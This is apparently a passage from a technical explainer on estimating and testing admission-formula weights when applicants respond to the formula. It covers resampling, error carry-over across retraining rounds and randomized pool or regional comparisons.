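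The negative weights on grades need particular caution. In the simulation, lowering a grade is as hard for a student as raising it. Real students can lower their grades simply by doing less work, so many would probably do that in response to such a formula, and grades would soon stop identifying poorer students.

### How uncertain the combined estimate is

The policy gradient combines five estimates from the same applicants, so the errors in those estimates may be related. A college can allow for this by *resampling*. It draws applicants at random with replacement until it has a sample of the original size, keeping each person's random signs, report and outcome together. It then recalculates the density, the regressions and the policy gradient, and repeats the procedure at least a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results form an approximate confidence interval. If students at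 the same school have similar outcomes, the college should resample whole schools.

Resampling doesn't detect bias caused by changes that are too large or by an interval that is too wide for estimating the density. The college can check for this bias by recalculating the estimate with half the interval and, if the experiment used two sizes of change, with only the smaller changes. Resampling also doesn't show what would have happened at a different threshold, because the college observed outcomes only for the admissions it made.

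The denominator, which is the density minus the share effect of the threshold, may be too small to divide by safely. The college can avoid dividing by testing possible values of the policy gradient one at a time. If a value g₀ is correct, then

(model gradient − g₀) × denominator + outcome effect × share effect of β = 0

where the outcome effect is that of the threshold. The college calculates the left side for many values of g₀ and keeps those for which it is not significantly different from zero. In the main example, g₀ = −0.04 gives 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.10 = 0. Setting g₀ to zero gives −0.008, which has the same sign as the policy gradient because the denominator is positive. The college can therefore learn whether to raise or lower a weight without dividing by anything.

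The college has to repeat the experiment with the same weights to allow for common shocks that change the gradient from year to year. Suppose five annual estimates are −0.09, 0.02, −0.05, −0.07 and −0.01. Their mean is −0.04, with a standard error of 0.020. With only five years, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.02, so the college could not yet be confident that the gradient is negative in a typical year.

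### Errors carried over from earlier steps

Once the college starts changing its weights, an error in one step affects where the next one begins. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, work out how such errors accumulate during retraining. For small steps with a single weight, their result has the form

new variance = (1 − ac)² × old variance + a² × variance of the gradient

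where c is now the rate at which the retraining gradient changes with the weight. The same algebra should apply to policy gradient ascent near a peak, with c as the curvature of V, if each round brings new applicants and the bias is small.

Suppose c is 2, a is 0.05 and each gradient has a standard error of 0.2. The latest step alone gives the weight a standard error of 0.01, but after many steps the total is 0.023. A college that counted only the latest step would report a 95 percent interval less than half as wide as it should be. Only 61 percent of such intervals would contain the weight that error-free steps would have reached.

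Gao and colleagues found a milder version of this in a simulated loan market where the lender refits its model repeatedly. After 20 rounds with strong feedback, intervals that ignored earlier errors contained their target 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.7 percent for intervals that accounted for them. About 57 percent of each round's error carried over to the next. In three settings with weaker feedback, including one based on student records, at most 13 percent carried over, and accounting for earlier errors made almost no difference.

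To estimate how much carries over, the institution must either know how the data respond to the model or deploy an extra variant for each weight. The intervals are also for the stable model rather than the best one.

*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) also covers the case where an institution estimates how the data respond to its model, then uses that estimate to choose the best model. Errors in the estimated response carry over to the choice of model. In the earlier example, where the average of the data is a₁β + a₀, the best weight is −a₀/(2a₁). If the estimate of a₁ is 1 with a standard error of 0.10, the estimate of a₀ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and the two errors are independent, then the estimated best weight is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.035. If the true response is curved, this estimate and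 its standard error describe the weight that would be best if the response were a straight line.

### Testing the chosen model against the old one

The values recorded during the search tend to overstate how good the chosen model is. If a college picks the model with the highest estimated value from five equally good ones, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the chosen model will look better than it is by 0.06 on average. The college should therefore test its final choice on new applicants, with no random changes to anyone's weights, and decide beforehand which outcome to compare and for how long.

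To compare the new weights with the old ones, the college can divide applicants at random into two pools, one for each set of weights, and give each pool its own threshold and the same share of places. With a single threshold, the test would not be fair, because the two groups would compete for the same places. Each applicant needs to know their pool's weights and its last threshold. Each pool then works like a smaller version of the whole population under one model, so the comparison includes the effect of the moving threshold. Shocks that change both averages equally cancel out.

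With 10,000 applicants in each pool and a standard deviation of 1 in outcomes, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.014, so the college would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gain of 0.04. It should count only the years after both thresholds have settled, and it should compare results for richer and poorer applicants as well as the overall average.

An agency that works in several regions can deploy the new model in only some of them if treating applicants at the same school differently is impractical or unfair. Viviano and Rudder's design pairs comparable regions and compares their changes over time. If the average outcome rises from 1.80 to 1.95 in the region with the new model and from 1.78 to 1.83 in the paired region, the estimated gain is 0.10. The estimate assumes that both regions would have changed equally under the same model, and its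 precision depends more on the number of regions than on the number of people.

Comparing regions can also reveal effects that comparing pools would miss, such as a rise in the price of local tutoring. Where people adapt slowly, the institution can keep a small pool or a few regions on the old model after the switch to see whether the gain lasts.
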